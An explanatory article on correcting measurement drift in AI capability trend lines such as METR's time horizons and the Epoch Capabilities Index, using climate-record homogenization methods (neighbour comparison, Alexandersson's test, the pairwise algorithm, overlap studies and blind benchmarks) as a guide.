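# Correcting measurement drift in long-run trend lines of AI capability

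## What is measurement drift in a record of AI progress?

Measurement drift is change in a record that comes from how something is measured, not from the thing itself. The weather station at Port Lincoln, South Australia, moved from the town, near the coast, to an airport several miles inland, where the days are cooler on average. Joining the two sets of readings end to end would show a sudden cooling that never happened. The Royal Statistical Society (RSS) uses this case in *Adjustment of climate data over time*, an explainer for the public. Climatologists call such a change an inhomogeneity, and call the work of finding and adjusting for it homogenization.

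Records of AI progress have the same weakness. Most are capability series, which plot scores or indices for successive AI models against the models' release dates. Over the years, testers have replaced tasks, rewritten the software that surrounds a model during a test, and revised the scoring, and some test questions have ended up in the models' training data. Part of the slope on a chart may therefore come from these changes rather than from changes in capability.

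### What goes into a score

A benchmark is a set of tasks with a rule for marking them. SWE-bench Verified, a well-known programming benchmark, has 500 tasks, each a real problem report from one of 12 open-source Python projects on the code-sharing site GitHub. The model gets the report and the project's code, which it edits to fix the problem. Unit tests, small programs that check whether code behaves correctly, then determine whether the fix worked, and the score is the percentage of reports resolved. Ninety-three software developers vetted the set, with three reviewing each task, but the research group Epoch AI, which runs the benchmark on new models, estimates in *SWE-bench Verified* that 5 to 10% of the tasks are faulty.

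A language model by itself only produces text. To repair a program, it needs a harness (some sources say "scaffold"), the software that passes it instructions, runs its commands and returns the results. Epoch AI's harness runs a simple loop in which the model takes one action, then receives the output and a reminder of how many tokens (the word fragments that models read and write) it has left. The harness provides a command line and two editing tools. A run ends once the model has used 2 million fresh tokens or reread 20 million stored ones.

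The evaluation protocol is everything the tester fixes: the tasks, the harness, the number of attempts, the scoring rule and any statistical model that turns raw results into a published figure. Protocols for the same benchmark differ between testers. Epoch AI leaves out 16 of the 500 tasks because they do not run reliably on its machines. OpenAI used 477 tasks for GPT-5, and Anthropic used 489 for Claude Sonnet 3.7 and all 500 for later models. These omissions have little effect on scores. Leaving out Epoch AI's 16, for example, would move GPT-5 Mini from 59.9% to 59.8% on another version of the test. Scores rose significantly, however, when Epoch AI overhauled its harness, test environments and token limits together on 12 February 2026.

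Contamination is a separate problem in which a model's training data includes test items or their solutions. It can raise a score without making the model any better at repairing unfamiliar code. The reports in SWE-bench Verified come from public projects, so the human repairs are public too. During a run, Epoch AI blocks network access and removes the project history that follows the report, so that the model cannot look up the answer. Neither precaution helps if the answer was already in the model's training data.

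### The measurement equation

For the *i*-th model in a capability series, the reading splits into three parts:

*y*ᵢ = *c*ᵢ + *d*ᵢ + *e*ᵢ

Here *y*ᵢ is the reading. The capability *c*ᵢ is the average score the model would get under a reference protocol that is the same for every model, on tasks it had not seen in training. The instrument effect *d*ᵢ is whatever the actual protocol and any contamination add or subtract, and the noise *e*ᵢ is random variation in the particular runs. All four are in base-2 logarithms, so one unit is one doubling. Because logarithms turn multiplication into addition, a new harness that makes a model's measured ability 1.5 times as large adds 0.58 doublings to the reading, whether the model is weak or strong.

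Forecasters usually fit a straight line through such readings by least squares. The slope of that line is

slope(*y*) = Σ(*t*ᵢ − *t̄*)*y*ᵢ / Σ(*t*ᵢ − *t̄*)²,

where *t*ᵢ is the release date and *t̄* the average release date. This is a weighted sum of the readings, with weights that depend only on the dates, so it splits the way the readings do: slope(*y*) = slope(*c*) + slope(*d*) + slope(*e*). Take three models that come out a year apart, leave the noise aside, and suppose that a better harness, which doubles the reading, arrives just before the third.

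| | Year 0 | Year 1 | Year 2 | Fitted slope (doublings per year) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Capability | 0 | 2 | 4 | 2.0 |
| Instrument effect | 0 | 0 | 1 | 0.5 |
| Reading | 0 | 2 | 5 | 2.5 |

Capability doubles every 6 months in this example, but the chart shows a doubling every 4.8 months. The mistake can't be detected from the readings alone, because each model has only one reading, which combines its true capability with any change in the instrument. Separating the two requires outside evidence, which may be an overlap (a period or set of cases measured with both the old and the new instrument) or a reference series (a second record that shares the true signal but not the instrument change).

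An instrument effect that is the same for every model shifts the whole trend line up or down without changing its growth rate, so a record can be unreliable about levels and fairly reliable about trends. *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026) reanalysed the best-known series, which expresses a model's ability as the time human experts need for a task. An error in those human times as large as the spread between one person and another would move the models' results by a factor of 2.3 in either direction, or 1.2 doublings. The doubling time changed by less than 10% in every variant of the analysis. The check did not cover one possible bias. If the people whose times were used for the harder tasks were also more skilled, the error would grow with difficulty and bend the trend, because later models are the ones that reach the hard tasks.

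The line between capability and instrument is partly a matter of choice. Developers now sell models together with their own harnesses, such as Anthropic's Claude Code and OpenAI's Codex, and customers benefit from both. A better harness may count as progress when measuring what AI products can do, but its effect has to be removed when measuring how fast the models themselves improve. The equation works for either purpose once the reference protocol is stated, but a series becomes misleading if the choice changes partway through and nobody marks where.

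### Breaks, gradual drift and noise

A break is an inhomogeneity that appears as a step at a single date. The move at Port Lincoln caused one. Epoch AI's February 2026 overhaul would have caused another in its SWE-bench Verified series, but Epoch AI retested key models and left older results off its default graph.

Some drift builds up gradually. As a town spreads around a weather station, it warms the thermometer a little more each year, and RSS warns that both sudden and gradual changes can produce spurious trends at individual stations. Contamination could affect AI scores in the same way if each new generation of models trains on more copies of a test and its published solutions. Gradual drift is harder to catch than a break because a slow rise in the instrument effect has the same shape as progress, whereas a break leaves a jump that somebody may notice and trace to a date.

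Random noise is different again because it pushes readings up as often as down. It tends to cancel over many models but can still be very large for one. According to the newsletter Understanding AI, the confidence interval for Claude Opus 4.6 in the best-known series ran from 5 hours to 66 hours, or 3.7 doublings. "When we say the measurement is extremely noisy, we really mean it," wrote David Rein, one of the researchers who produce the series. Testing more models reduces this uncertainty, but it doesn't correct an error that all the models share, such as a wrong figure for how long a human takes on a task that every model attempts.

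### The two records that forecasters use most

The series that Rein works on measures time horizons and comes from METR (Model Evaluation and Threat Research), a nonprofit that tests AI models for dangerous abilities. A model's time horizon is how long humans take to complete tasks at which the model is predicted to succeed with a given probability, usually 50%. METR estimates it from a curve fitted to the model's successes and failures. The tasks are mostly software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity. Nguyen and Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, count 228 of them and give GPT-4 a horizon of 4 minutes. By May 2026 the newest models had become too capable for the suite, and METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* now carries a warning that measurements above 16 hours are unreliable. In November METR published an update,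 Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026), *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, whose full title adds that those capabilities "are getting harder to measure". The update introduced far longer and more open-ended tasks, as Newsroom America (2026) reported in *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks*. Testers thus tend to change their tests just when the measurements are highest and least certain, which makes it especially hard to see whether a trend has changed.

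The chart is among the most widely read in the field. Kevin Roose of the New York Times, in *How do you measure an AI boom?* (2026), described researchers and Wall Street investors poring over it and AI companies competing for the top score. He gave the doubling time as roughly seven months over the whole record and three to four months for recent models. *Is METR Underestimating LLM Time Horizons?* notes that the estimates also feature prominently in forecasts such as AI 2027, a widely read scenario of rapid AI development. Nguyen and Fithian say the chart helped prompt calls to slow AI development, including from the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio and the US senator Bernie Sanders. It also has critics, including the AI researcher Nathan Witkin, whom Roose quotes as calling the method "a hair's breadth from being totally useless".

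The Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI) puts AI models on a single scale of ability, which Epoch AI estimated from 41 benchmarks as of June 2026. Where the same models have taken several tests, a statistical model can estimate the difficulty of the tests and the ability of the models together. The index therefore keeps rising after any one benchmark becomes too easy. Its units have no meaning on their own, and Epoch AI says that only comparisons between models are meaningful. In *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (2025), Ho, Denain and colleagues describe the method and use it to make simple forecasts, estimate how fast algorithms improve, and detect sudden accelerations of the kind that might follow once AI systems do AI research.

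Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy, its set of safety commitments, has a threshold that depends on the slope of a capability trend. Cotra (2026), in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, explains that Anthropic crosses it when overall capabilities progress, or Anthropic expects them to progress, at twice the fastest sustained rate from before AI contributed much to the research, and automation is a plausible cause. Ajeya Cotra, who works at METR, thinks Anthropic has already crossed it, based on METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, summarises the assessment's central estimate as a doubled rate of progress, with an interval from about 1.3 to 3 times, and says that Anthropic's progress on the ECI since October 2025 has also been about twice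 as fast as before.

A modest drift would matter a good deal here. If true progress sped up from 2 to 3 doublings a year, and better harnesses added 1 more in the later period only, the measured rate would rise from 2 to 4, so a 1.5-fold acceleration would look like a 2-fold one. Scores can also differ because they come from different versions of the ECI. Anthropic keeps an internal version that uses internal benchmarks as well as external ones, so its scores are not directly comparable with Epoch AI's, as *Over eight months of progress in two* points out. Anthropic (2026) distinguishes this version from the public one in the system card (the safety and capability report) for its model Claude Mythos Preview.

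Agreement between the ECI and METR's time horizons would be reassuring if their errors were independent. Epoch AI's *Have AI capabilities accelerated* fitted several candidate curves to four measures and found strong evidence of acceleration in three, including these two. Gregory Lewis argues in *General capability and capabilities generally have no good y-axis* (2026) that people build and choose benchmarks with current models in mind, so the 2024 speed-up in both records may be a shared artefact. His argument shows only that such an artefact is possible, but that possibility makes a second capability series a weaker check on the first than it looks.

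### A Keeling Curve for AI?

The Keeling Curve is the record of atmospheric carbon dioxide that Charles David Keeling began in Hawaii in 1958. Jacob Steinhardt, of the AI evaluation organisation Transluce, applied the example to AI in his February 2026 essay *Building technology to drive AI governance*. He argues that measurement comes before regulation, that monitoring temperature and carbon dioxide laid the foundation for modern climate policy, and that AI needs measures that similarly show where things are heading. His examples are METR's time horizons and Epoch AI's tracking of the computing power used to train models, which has grown four- to fivefold a year. He concedes that carbon dioxide was a natural target because scientists understood the chain from emissions to warming, while the right target for AI is "less obvious".

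Drew Nguyen and William Fithian, statisticians at the University of California, Berkeley, replied in October 2026 with an objection to the measurement itself. Unlike the Keeling Curve, which plots a physical quantity, METR's plot shows a statistical estimate that depends on a model of how task length relates to difficulty, and other people can criticise and improve that model. METR's method assumes that a task's difficulty for an AI rises in a straight line with the logarithm of the human time. Nguyen and Fithian let the line bend and found it almost flat between 2 and 30 minutes, so going from 3 minutes to 30 is much easier for an AI than going from 30 minutes to 5 hours, though both are tenfold jumps. Their version predicted held-out results better on all 12 of their measures. It also moved some horizons outside METR's published 95% intervals without any new test runs. They do not dispute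 the exponential growth itself.

The plot can still be useful for policy despite their objection, since governments routinely act on statistical estimates. But the objection suggests that the global temperature series is a closer match for METR's plot than the climate record Steinhardt chose. Climatologists estimate global temperature from tens of thousands of weather stations, along with ships, buoys, balloons and satellites, and they have moved and replaced the instruments over the years. RSS says that very few century-long records need no adjustment, and that adjustment tries to show what the long-term trend would look like if every observation came from the current station with the current technology.

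Correcting an AI trend line for measurement drift means estimating what the curve would look like if every model since 2019 had faced today's tasks in today's harness, without having seen the answers. Climatologists have been correcting their records for changes in instruments for decades, and they have found ways to test whether the corrections are any good. METR published its first time-horizon plot only in March 2025. The question is how much AI researchers can learn from climatologists.

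## How do climatologists find and correct a change of instrument?

The US government tracks national temperature with the US Historical Climatology Network, a set of 1,218 long-running stations. About 850 of them replaced their liquid-in-glass thermometers with electronic sensors, most in the mid- and late 1980s. *The U.S. Historical Climatology Network Monthly Temperature Data, Version 2* (Menne, Williams and Vose, 2009) cites an earlier comparison of sites that changed the thermometer without moving it. After the change, recorded daily highs were about 0.4 °C lower and daily lows about 0.3 °C higher. The network's daily mean is halfway between the high and the low, so it fell by only about 0.05 °C, and anyone who looked only at means could easily have missed the change.

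The effect also varied considerably between stations. When Menne and colleagues examined the stations individually, they found a statistically significant shift at only about 40% of them, averaging −0.52 °C for highs and +0.37 °C for lows. Many stations had moved when they got the new sensor, and the move had its own effect. An earlier version of the record had applied the same average correction to the converted stations, and that correction appears to have been too large for the network as a whole.

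A change in the time of observation distorted the long-run trend more. A maximum–minimum thermometer shows the highest and lowest temperatures since its last reset. If an observer resets it late on a very hot afternoon, while the air is still hot, that afternoon may also supply the next day's high. Morning readings can count a cold dawn twice in the same way. Before the 1940s most US observers took their readings near sunset, as the Weather Bureau instructed, but over the following decades they switched to mornings because hydrologists needed the data then. Each switch caused a break in one station's record, but because the switches were spread over decades, the national average drifted gradually towards cooler readings.

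Climatologists can calculate the bias from a change in reading time by using hourly records to work out what an observer would have written down at any given hour. Menne and colleagues used a method developed from hourly data at 79 stations, which later researchers confirmed at 500. Removing the bias raises the trend in highs by 0.015 °C per decade and in lows by 0.022 °C per decade, or about 0.17 and 0.25 °C from 1895 to 2007.

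| US trend, 1895–2007 (°C per decade) | Daily highs | Daily lows |
|---|---|---|
| Raw readings | 0.018 | 0.054 |
| Corrected for time of observation | 0.033 | 0.076 |
| Corrected for all detected changes | 0.064 | 0.075 |

The raw readings thus hid more than two-thirds of the warming in daily highs.

At sea, the main recent change of instrument is from ships to buoys, which have taken many of the readings since the 1980s. Ships measure the temperature of water collected in buckets or drawn in to cool the engine. They read about 0.12 °C warmer than buoys on average, largely because the engine room warms the intake water. If the buoys' share of readings rose from 10% to 90% over twenty years, the uncorrected average would drift down by 0.12 × 0.8, or about 0.1 °C, and would hide that much warming. NOAA, the US agency for the oceans and atmosphere, combines readings from ships, buoys and Argo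 floats (free-drifting instruments) in its current sea-surface record, so it has to put them all on one scale.

In these three cases climatologists knew what had changed, but often they don't. Menne and colleagues detected about 13,000 artificial shifts in the US network's high and low temperature series, roughly one for every 15 to 20 years of each series, and about half matched no change noted in the station's records. Finding those required a method that uses only the temperature readings.

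### Subtracting the neighbours

Searching a single record for jumps doesn't work well, because the climate can jump too. In *Homogeneity of 20th Century European Daily Temperature and Precipitation Series*, Wijngaard, Klein Tank and Können (2003) tested the annual mean temperature at the Dutch station of Eelde and found a break around 1987. They concluded that the climate had changed, because nothing in the station's history explained the break and other Dutch stations showed the same jump. Eelde's real changes of instrument were a new ventilated shelter in 1948, a move from the city to the airport in 1951, and a lowering of the sensor in 1959. Together these widened the gap between daily highs and lows by about 1 °C, but they hardly showed in the annual mean.

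Relative homogenization avoids the problem by comparing each station with its neighbours. Let the station under test read *Y*ₜ = *u*ₜ + *v*ₜ + noise, where *u*ₜ is the regional climate and *v*ₜ the effect of the station's own site and instruments. A reference series from nearby stations reads *R*ₜ = *u*ₜ + noise. Subtracting one from the other gives

*Q*ₜ = *Y*ₜ − *R*ₜ = *v*ₜ + noise.

Subtracting a neighboring station's record removes the climate variation the two stations share, so a change of instrument appears as a step in an otherwise level line. Subtraction usually reduces the noise too. If two series have the same variance σ² and a correlation of *r*, their difference has variance 2σ²(1 − *r*), which is smaller than σ² whenever *r* is above ½. At *r* = 0.9, the standard deviation of the difference is only 45% of the original, so a break of a given size is more than twice as large relative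 to the noise.

The reference is usually a weighted average of several neighbours. According to *Homogeneity Testing and Adjustment of Climatic Time Series in Finland* (Tuomenvirta, 2002), each neighbour's weight is often the square of its correlation with the station, although the Finnish work mostly used equal weights. Before averaging, climatologists shift each neighbour's record so that its mean matches the station's over the same years. Otherwise, a warm neighbour with a gap in its record would cause a false step in the average. For rainfall, they use ratios instead of differences, because a badly placed gauge misses a proportion of the rain rather than a fixed amount.

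The method doesn't work for stations without suitable neighbours. Lundstad, Dobler and colleagues report in *Automated Homogenisation of Early Instrumental Temperature Data at the Global Scale* that one automated program left out Ulaanbaatar for lack of a neighbour, and two left out Dawes Point in Australia, whose record runs from 1788 to 1853, because no other station was close enough in time or place. The method also fails when all the stations change together, as Wijngaard and colleagues point out. The reference then contains the same step as the station, so subtracting the reference removes the step along with the climate signal.

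### Alexandersson's test

A difference series always fluctuates, so climatologists have to decide whether an apparent step is larger than chance would produce. The most widely used test for this is the standard normal homogeneity test, which Hans Alexandersson introduced in *A homogeneity test applied to precipitation data* (1986). The test starts by comparing a station with those around it.

The test first standardizes the difference series by subtracting its mean and dividing by its standard deviation, which gives values *z*₁ to *z*ₙ. For each possible break after year *k*, it then computes

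T(*k*) = *k* · (*z̄*₁)² + (*n* − *k*) · (*z̄*₂)²,

where *z̄*₁ is the average of the first *k* values and *z̄*₂ the average of the rest. T(*k*) is the amount by which the sum of squared deviations falls when two levels, one before year *k* and one after it, replace a single level. The year with the largest T is the most likely date of a break.

Suppose 20 years of standardized differences average −0.8 over the first ten years and +0.8 over the last ten. Then T(10) = 10 × 0.64 + 10 × 0.64 = 12.8. For a 20-year series, Wijngaard and colleagues give critical values of 6.95 at the 5% level and 9.56 at the 1% level. T(10) exceeds both, so the test finds a break at the 1% level. If the differences have a standard deviation of 0.25 °C, the jump of 1.6 standard deviations is 0.4 °C, the size of the thermometer effect on US daily highs.

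No simple formula gives exact critical values, so statisticians find them by simulation. Rienzner and Ieva, in *Critical values improvement for the Standard Normal Homogeneity Test*, generated 30 million random series without breaks for each of 109 series lengths, computed the largest T for each series, and took the value that the chosen percentage of them exceeded. The threshold is high because the test checks every year, and one may look like a break by chance. If the station's records give the date of the change in advance, testing that date alone in a 20-year series requires a T of only about 3.9, so the test can detect smaller breaks.

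The size of T also depends on where the break falls. Because the standardized values average zero, the formula reduces to

T(*k*) = *D*² · *k*(*n* − *k*)/*n*,

where *D* is the jump between the two levels. The jump of 1.6 gives 12.8 in the middle of the 20 years but only 4.6 if it comes two years before the end, which is too small to count. False alarms are a problem in the same place. A single freak final year about 2.6 standard deviations from the mean is enough to push T past the 5% threshold, and Lundstad and colleagues warn that the test may produce false breaks near the beginning and end of a series. A recent change of instrument is thus the hardest kind to confirm.

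Tuomenvirta gives a real case from Turku airport in Finland. The ratio of the airport's annual rainfall to its neighbours' rose in 1979, with a T of 18.1, far above the threshold. The station had moved within the airport grounds, and the gauge at the new site caught about 8% more. Tuomenvirta multiplied the earlier years' totals by 1.08, ran the test again and no longer found the break.

Alexandersson's test is designed to find one break, but a long record usually has several. Climatologists usually split the series at the break it finds, test each piece, and repeat until no piece contains a significant step. Rienzner and Ieva note that this becomes unreliable when a jump up is followed by an equal jump down, as when a faulty sensor reads high for a few years before somebody replaces it, because neither jump cleanly separates the series into a low part and a high part.

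### The pairwise algorithm

The neighbouring stations used as a reference have changed their instruments too. A break in one neighbour's record affects the neighbours' average and may look like a break in the station being tested. Menne and Williams (2009), in *Homogenization of Temperature Series via Pairwise Comparisons*, simulated 1,000 groups in which the station being tested had no breaks and each of its five neighbours had two. The usual method, which compares the station with a weighted average of its neighbours, never correctly found that the station had no breaks. Menne and Williams's pairwise method did so 95% of the time.

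Menne and Williams compare stations two at a time instead of using the average. Their algorithm, which produced the corrected US figures above, works as follows.

It first finds the 100 nearest stations to each target station and ranks them by correlation. It keeps the best 40, swapping in others where needed so that at least seven have data at any time, if possible. The correlation uses changes from one month to the next, because a break affects only one such change but shifts every later reading. Tuomenvirta gives the example of two stations 8 km apart at Hattula in Finland that recorded cloud cover for decades. Their annual figures had a correlation of −0.16, but their year-to-year changes had a correlation of 0.84. The two stations were mostly under the same sky, but changes of observer had probably put breaks in the records.

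The algorithm then subtracts each neighbour from the target, which gives up to 40 difference series, and runs Alexandersson's test on each at the 5% level, splitting and retesting as it goes. A slow drift can fool the test, because a rising line has a lower average in its first half than in its second. The algorithm therefore fits five shapes around each apparent break. These are a flat line, a slope, a step, a step on a constant slope, and a step where the slope also changes. It chooses the shape with the lowest Bayesian information criterion,

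BIC = *n* log(SSE/*n*) + *p* log *n*,

where SSE is the sum of squared errors, *n* the number of months and *p* the number of quantities that the shape needs, from one for the flat line to five for the most complicated. The second term penalizes complexity, so a step has to fit clearly better than a plain slope to survive.

Each surviving break comes from one of two stations, but the difference between their readings doesn't show which. Suppose that stations A, B, C and D all measure the same region and A gets a new thermometer in 1985. The differences A−B, A−C and A−D all have a break in that year, while B−C, B−D and C−D have none. The algorithm counts each break against both stations in the pair, so A has three counts and the others have one each. It assigns the break to A, removes the matching count from each of the other three, and repeats until no station has more than one count for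 any date. If the test had missed the break in A−D, A would still have two counts against one each for B and C. With only two stations, the counts would tie and the algorithm couldn't tell which station had changed.

Assigning breaks to the wrong stations can weaken the final correction even when all the dates are right. In *Homogenization of Temperature Data*, Kevin C (2015) wrote a simple 150-line homogenization program and tested it on artificial records with known answers. It recovered only part of the correction to the trend. When he assigned the breaks to the right stations, he recovered the rest.

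The algorithm then uses the station's documented history to help date each break. The test dates small breaks less precisely than large ones, so comparisons with different neighbours give a cluster of dates around the true one. If the history lists an event within the likely range, the algorithm uses that event's date. Otherwise it uses the most common date in the cluster. It also adds documented changes that the test was too weak to detect. At Chula Vista in California, it found two significant breaks in daily high temperatures, and both matched documented station moves, in January 1982 and April 1985.

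Climatologists can trace measurement errors through metadata, the records of how data were collected and processed. *Addressing the World War 2 Warm Anomaly in HadSST.4.2.0.0* (Sandford and Rayner, 2026) describes an update to the sea-surface temperature record of the Met Office, Britain's weather service. One large set of Japanese ship readings was too cold because whoever put them on punched cards had dropped the tenths of a degree, a practice documented in the manual for the cards. Adding back the average loss of 0.45 °C raised the global sea-surface temperature estimate for the 1930s by about 0.1 °C.

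Correcting only the documented changes can bias the result. In the US network, documented changes lowered the recorded daily lows more often than they raised them, while undocumented changes tended to raise them. The earlier version of the record corrected only the documented changes, which added false warming to the lows. A separate correction for the growth of towns partly offset this, but the trend in daily lows was still 0.090 °C per decade, compared with 0.075 °C in the version that uses the pairwise algorithm.

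The last step is to estimate the size of each break. The algorithm compares the difference series before and after the break for every neighbour that has no break of its own for at least 24 months on either side. Each neighbour gives one estimate, and the algorithm takes the median if there are at least three. If five neighbours put the shift at −0.52, −0.45, −0.41, −0.38 and −0.10 °C, the adjustment is −0.41, and the outlying −0.10 has little effect. If the estimates vary so widely that the shift could be zero, the algorithm leaves the record unchanged. Otherwise it adjusts all the earlier readings to match the latest ones, because a station's current instruments are the easiest standard to keep using.

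The pairwise algorithm is designed to limit false detections, even if it misses some real breaks. In simulations it found about two-thirds of the breaks in monthly data, and most of those it missed were small. When every station in a group had two breaks, it found 37% of the target station's breaks, while the method with an averaged reference found 50%. But 46% of the breaks reported by the averaged-reference method were false, compared with 8.5% for the pairwise algorithm.

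Gradual drift is still hard to correct. The algorithm can recognize a slope, but it corrects one with a series of steps, because the drift may seem to start and end at different times when the station is compared with different neighbours. Menne and colleagues defend this approach with the example of a tree that grows beside a thermometer for years until somebody cuts it down. Correcting only the sudden change at the end would leave the slow change in the record as a false trend. They found that the steps removed most of a local warming at Reno, Nevada, which began in the 1970s, possibly because the city was growing around the station.

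### Solving for all the corrections together

The pairwise algorithm estimates the size of each break separately and discards data when a neighbouring station has a break too close to the one being measured. Another approach estimates all the corrections in the network at once. Domonkos (2025), in *Benova and Cenova Models in the Homogenization of Climatic Time Series*, argues for this approach on the grounds that many breaks are too small to detect precisely and their combined effect on the trend matters more than any single break.

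Suppose two stations each have three years of readings, and the regional climate warms by 0.2 °C a year. After year 1, station A switches to a new instrument that reads 1 °C too high, and station B switches to the same type of instrument after year 2.

| °C | Year 1 | Year 2 | Year 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| True climate | 0 | 0.2 | 0.4 |
| Station A | 0 | 1.2 | 1.4 |
| Station B | 0 | 0.2 | 1.4 |
| Average of A and B | 0 | 0.7 | 1.4 |

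The average of the two stations warms by 0.7 °C a year, more than three times the true rate. The difference A−B is 0, 1, 0, which looks like a one-year fault in one of the stations. Once climatologists know the dates of the breaks, they can find the true trend from the readings. B's instrument did not change between years 1 and 2, and A's did not change between years 2 and 3, so the 0.2 °C rise at each station in those intervals is real warming. A's jump of 1.2 °C between years 1 and 2 must then be 0.2 °C of warming and 1.0 °C from the change of instrument. The same reasoning gives 1.0 °C for B's change of instrument.

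Benova does this for any number of stations by solving a set of equations. Each stretch of a station's record between two breaks has an equation in which the average estimated climate plus the station's effect equals the average reading. For station A in years 2 and 3, that gives 0.3 + 1.0 = 1.3. Each year also has an equation, in which the estimated climate plus the average station effect equals the average reading across stations. For year 2, that gives 0.2 + 0.5 = 0.7. The equations leave one constant undetermined, so they give changes in a station's bias but not the bias itself.

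Two French statisticians, Caussinus and Mestre, introduced the method in 2004 as ANOVA, and others later renamed it because that word already meant analysis of variance. Domonkos considers it the optimal way to calculate the corrections once the breaks have been dated, and most of the remaining error then comes from wrong dates or missed breaks. The method can't help when all the stations change together. If A and B had both got the new instrument after year 1, no station would have stayed unchanged between years 1 and 2, and a rise of 1.2 °C in both could have been any mixture of climate and instrument. Domonkos lists such clusters of breaks among the main threats to the whole approach and notes that correct documentation may then be crucial.

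Cenova, a recent variant, deals with changes that affect cold and warm days differently. A single correction is often too simple for a station move. In 1983 the station at Oulu, Finland, moved from the town centre beside the sea to a university campus about 5 km inland. Tuomenvirta found that the December readings from the old site needed an average correction of −0.73 °C. A month 10 °C colder than usual needed about −1.5 °C, and a month 10 °C warmer needed almost none, because the sea had kept the town from getting as cold as the campus. For such cases RSS recommends percentile matching, which pairs the coldest days at one site with the coldest at the other, and so on up to the warmest.

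Most versions of percentile matching treat each break separately. Cenova instead uses a system of equations like Benova's for each band of the temperature distribution. These equations need an unbroken record, but only 5 to 10% of days fall within any one band, so Cenova fills the gaps with the average for the surrounding period. This flattens any real trend. In an artificial example with a steady warming of 0.05 °C a year, it produced a large error in the estimated size of a break. Domonkos therefore removes the network's shared trend first. He also compared the two methods at correcting averages, which both can do, and found that Cenova's errors were 14 to 24% higher where the breaks stood out clearly from the noise. He recommends Benova for averages and Cenova only for work on the full distribution, where Benova can't be used.

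### Running the old and new instruments together

All these methods reconstruct a comparison that nobody made at the time, and it is better to make the comparison when the change happens. According to RSS, it is standard practice to overlap observations, often for several years, when a station moves. Without that overlap, climatologists link the old site to the new one through other stations, normally at least ten. The monitoring principles of the Global Climate Observing System, an international programme, include a suitable overlap between old and new observing systems.

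An overlap between the old and new instruments gives a more precise correction than a comparison with a neighbouring station, because both instruments experience the same weather. If the monthly difference between them has a standard deviation of 0.3 °C, the average difference after 24 months has a standard error of 0.3/√24, or about 0.06 °C. Now suppose that the old instrument stopped on the day the new one started, and that the only neighbour's monthly difference from the station has a standard deviation of 0.5 °C. Comparing the 24 months before the change with the 24 months after gives a standard error of 0.5 × √(2/24), or about 0.14 °C, assuming the neighbour's own instruments stayed the same. More neighbours reduce the error, but an overlap doesn't need any, so it still works when a whole network changes instruments at once.

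The length of the overlap matters because the difference between the old and new readings may depend on conditions. Menne and colleagues note that the effect of a change often varies with the season, so a few summer months would not be enough. At Oulu, an overlap without a very cold December would have missed the largest corrections. Overlaps also require money and staff time, since somebody has to look after two stations, and they can't be arranged after the change. Tuomenvirta reports that in Finland, side-by-side measurements were available for only a few of the documented station moves.

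A change of instrument is harder to correct without overlapping readings. Ships and buoys have measured the same oceans for decades, so climatologists can compare their readings directly. They have no such comparison for the Second World War, when engine intakes suddenly replaced buckets as the main source of sea temperature readings. Buckets tend to read cool because the water loses heat on deck, and intakes tend to read warm. Even after correction, the Met Office's sea record was about 0.2 °C warmer from 1941 to 1945 than the average of the five years on either side, a bump that does not appear in the land record.

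Sandford and Rayner traced most of the wartime warm bump to the warm bias assumed for the intakes. The Met Office publishes 200 versions of its record, each with different plausible corrections. For the war years, these versions assumed an intake bias between 0 and 0.5 °C, and every version that assumed less than 0.2 °C had a warm bump. The bias was uncertain because the few studies before 1950 were very small and disagreed, and a 1972 study found a mean bias of 0.3 °C with a spread of about 0.9 °C in either direction. Sandford and Rayner narrowed the range to between 0.2 and 0.5 °C, which lowered the wartime temperatures by about 0.1 °C.

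They chose that range because it gave a bump of the size that earlier researchers had estimated by comparing subsets of the ship readings. So the 80% of new versions that have a bump of that size are not independent evidence for the correction. Side-by-side bucket and intake readings from a few hundred ships in 1941 would have been.

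## How do climatologists know that the corrections are right?

Nobody recorded the true temperature, so climatologists have to test their corrections indirectly. They can add breaks to an artificial record and see whether a correction program recovers the original. They can also compare a corrected record with measurements that weren't used to correct it.

### A blind test

Menne and Williams wrote the pairwise algorithm and simulated the records they tested it on. Someone who does both jobs can unintentionally tune the algorithm to the test. *Benchmarking homogenization algorithms for monthly data* (Venema, Mestre and colleagues, 2012) describes HOME, a European project that separated the jobs. Victor Venema of the University of Bonn generated the records alone and kept the answers secret until the deadline. Anyone could download the records and try to correct them. Climatologists submitted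 25 blind entries, some from automatic programs and some from methods that need an expert's judgement.

The main temperature test had 15 networks, with 111 stations in total and a century of monthly data. Venema imitated real records from Austria, France and Catalonia, including the way nearby stations vary together, and then added errors to the imitations. Each station had about five breaks per century. Their sizes followed a normal distribution with a standard deviation of 0.8 °C, so many were too small to notice. In 30% of the networks, 30% of the stations had a break at the same moment. One station in ten had a gradual drift lasting 30 to 60 years. Half of these drifts stayed in the record, like the warming from a growing town, and half ended suddenly, as when someone cuts down a tree. Venema also gave each network its own random long-term trend, so nobody could do well just by assuming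 that the climate had warmed.

Venema and colleagues scored the entries in several ways. The centred root mean square error compares the corrected series *h* with the true series *x* after subtracting each one's own mean:

CRMSE = √( average of [(*h*ₜ − *h̄*) − (*x*ₜ − *x̄*)]² )

Subtracting the means removes any constant offset, which is acceptable because homogenization is meant to make a series consistent over time, not to get its absolute level right. They also compared the straight-line trends in the corrected and true series, for single stations and for each network's average. Finally, they counted how many real breaks each entry found and how many break-free years it wrongly flagged.

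| | Trend error, single stations (°C per century) | Trend error, network averages (°C per century) | Real breaks found | Break-free years flagged |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Uncorrected records | 1.19 | 0.53 | – | – |
| PRODIGE (monthly version) | 0.32 | 0.27 | 39% | 2% |
| MASH | 0.35 | 0.33 | 63% | 9% |
| NOAA's pairwise algorithm | 0.69 | 0.48 | 34% | under 1% |
| Alexandersson's test (German weather service) | 0.73 | 0.52 | 12% | 1% |
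| Climatol | 0.72 | 0.69 | 38% | 1% |
| PMFred, without neighbours | 2.52 | 1.15 | 21% | 1% |

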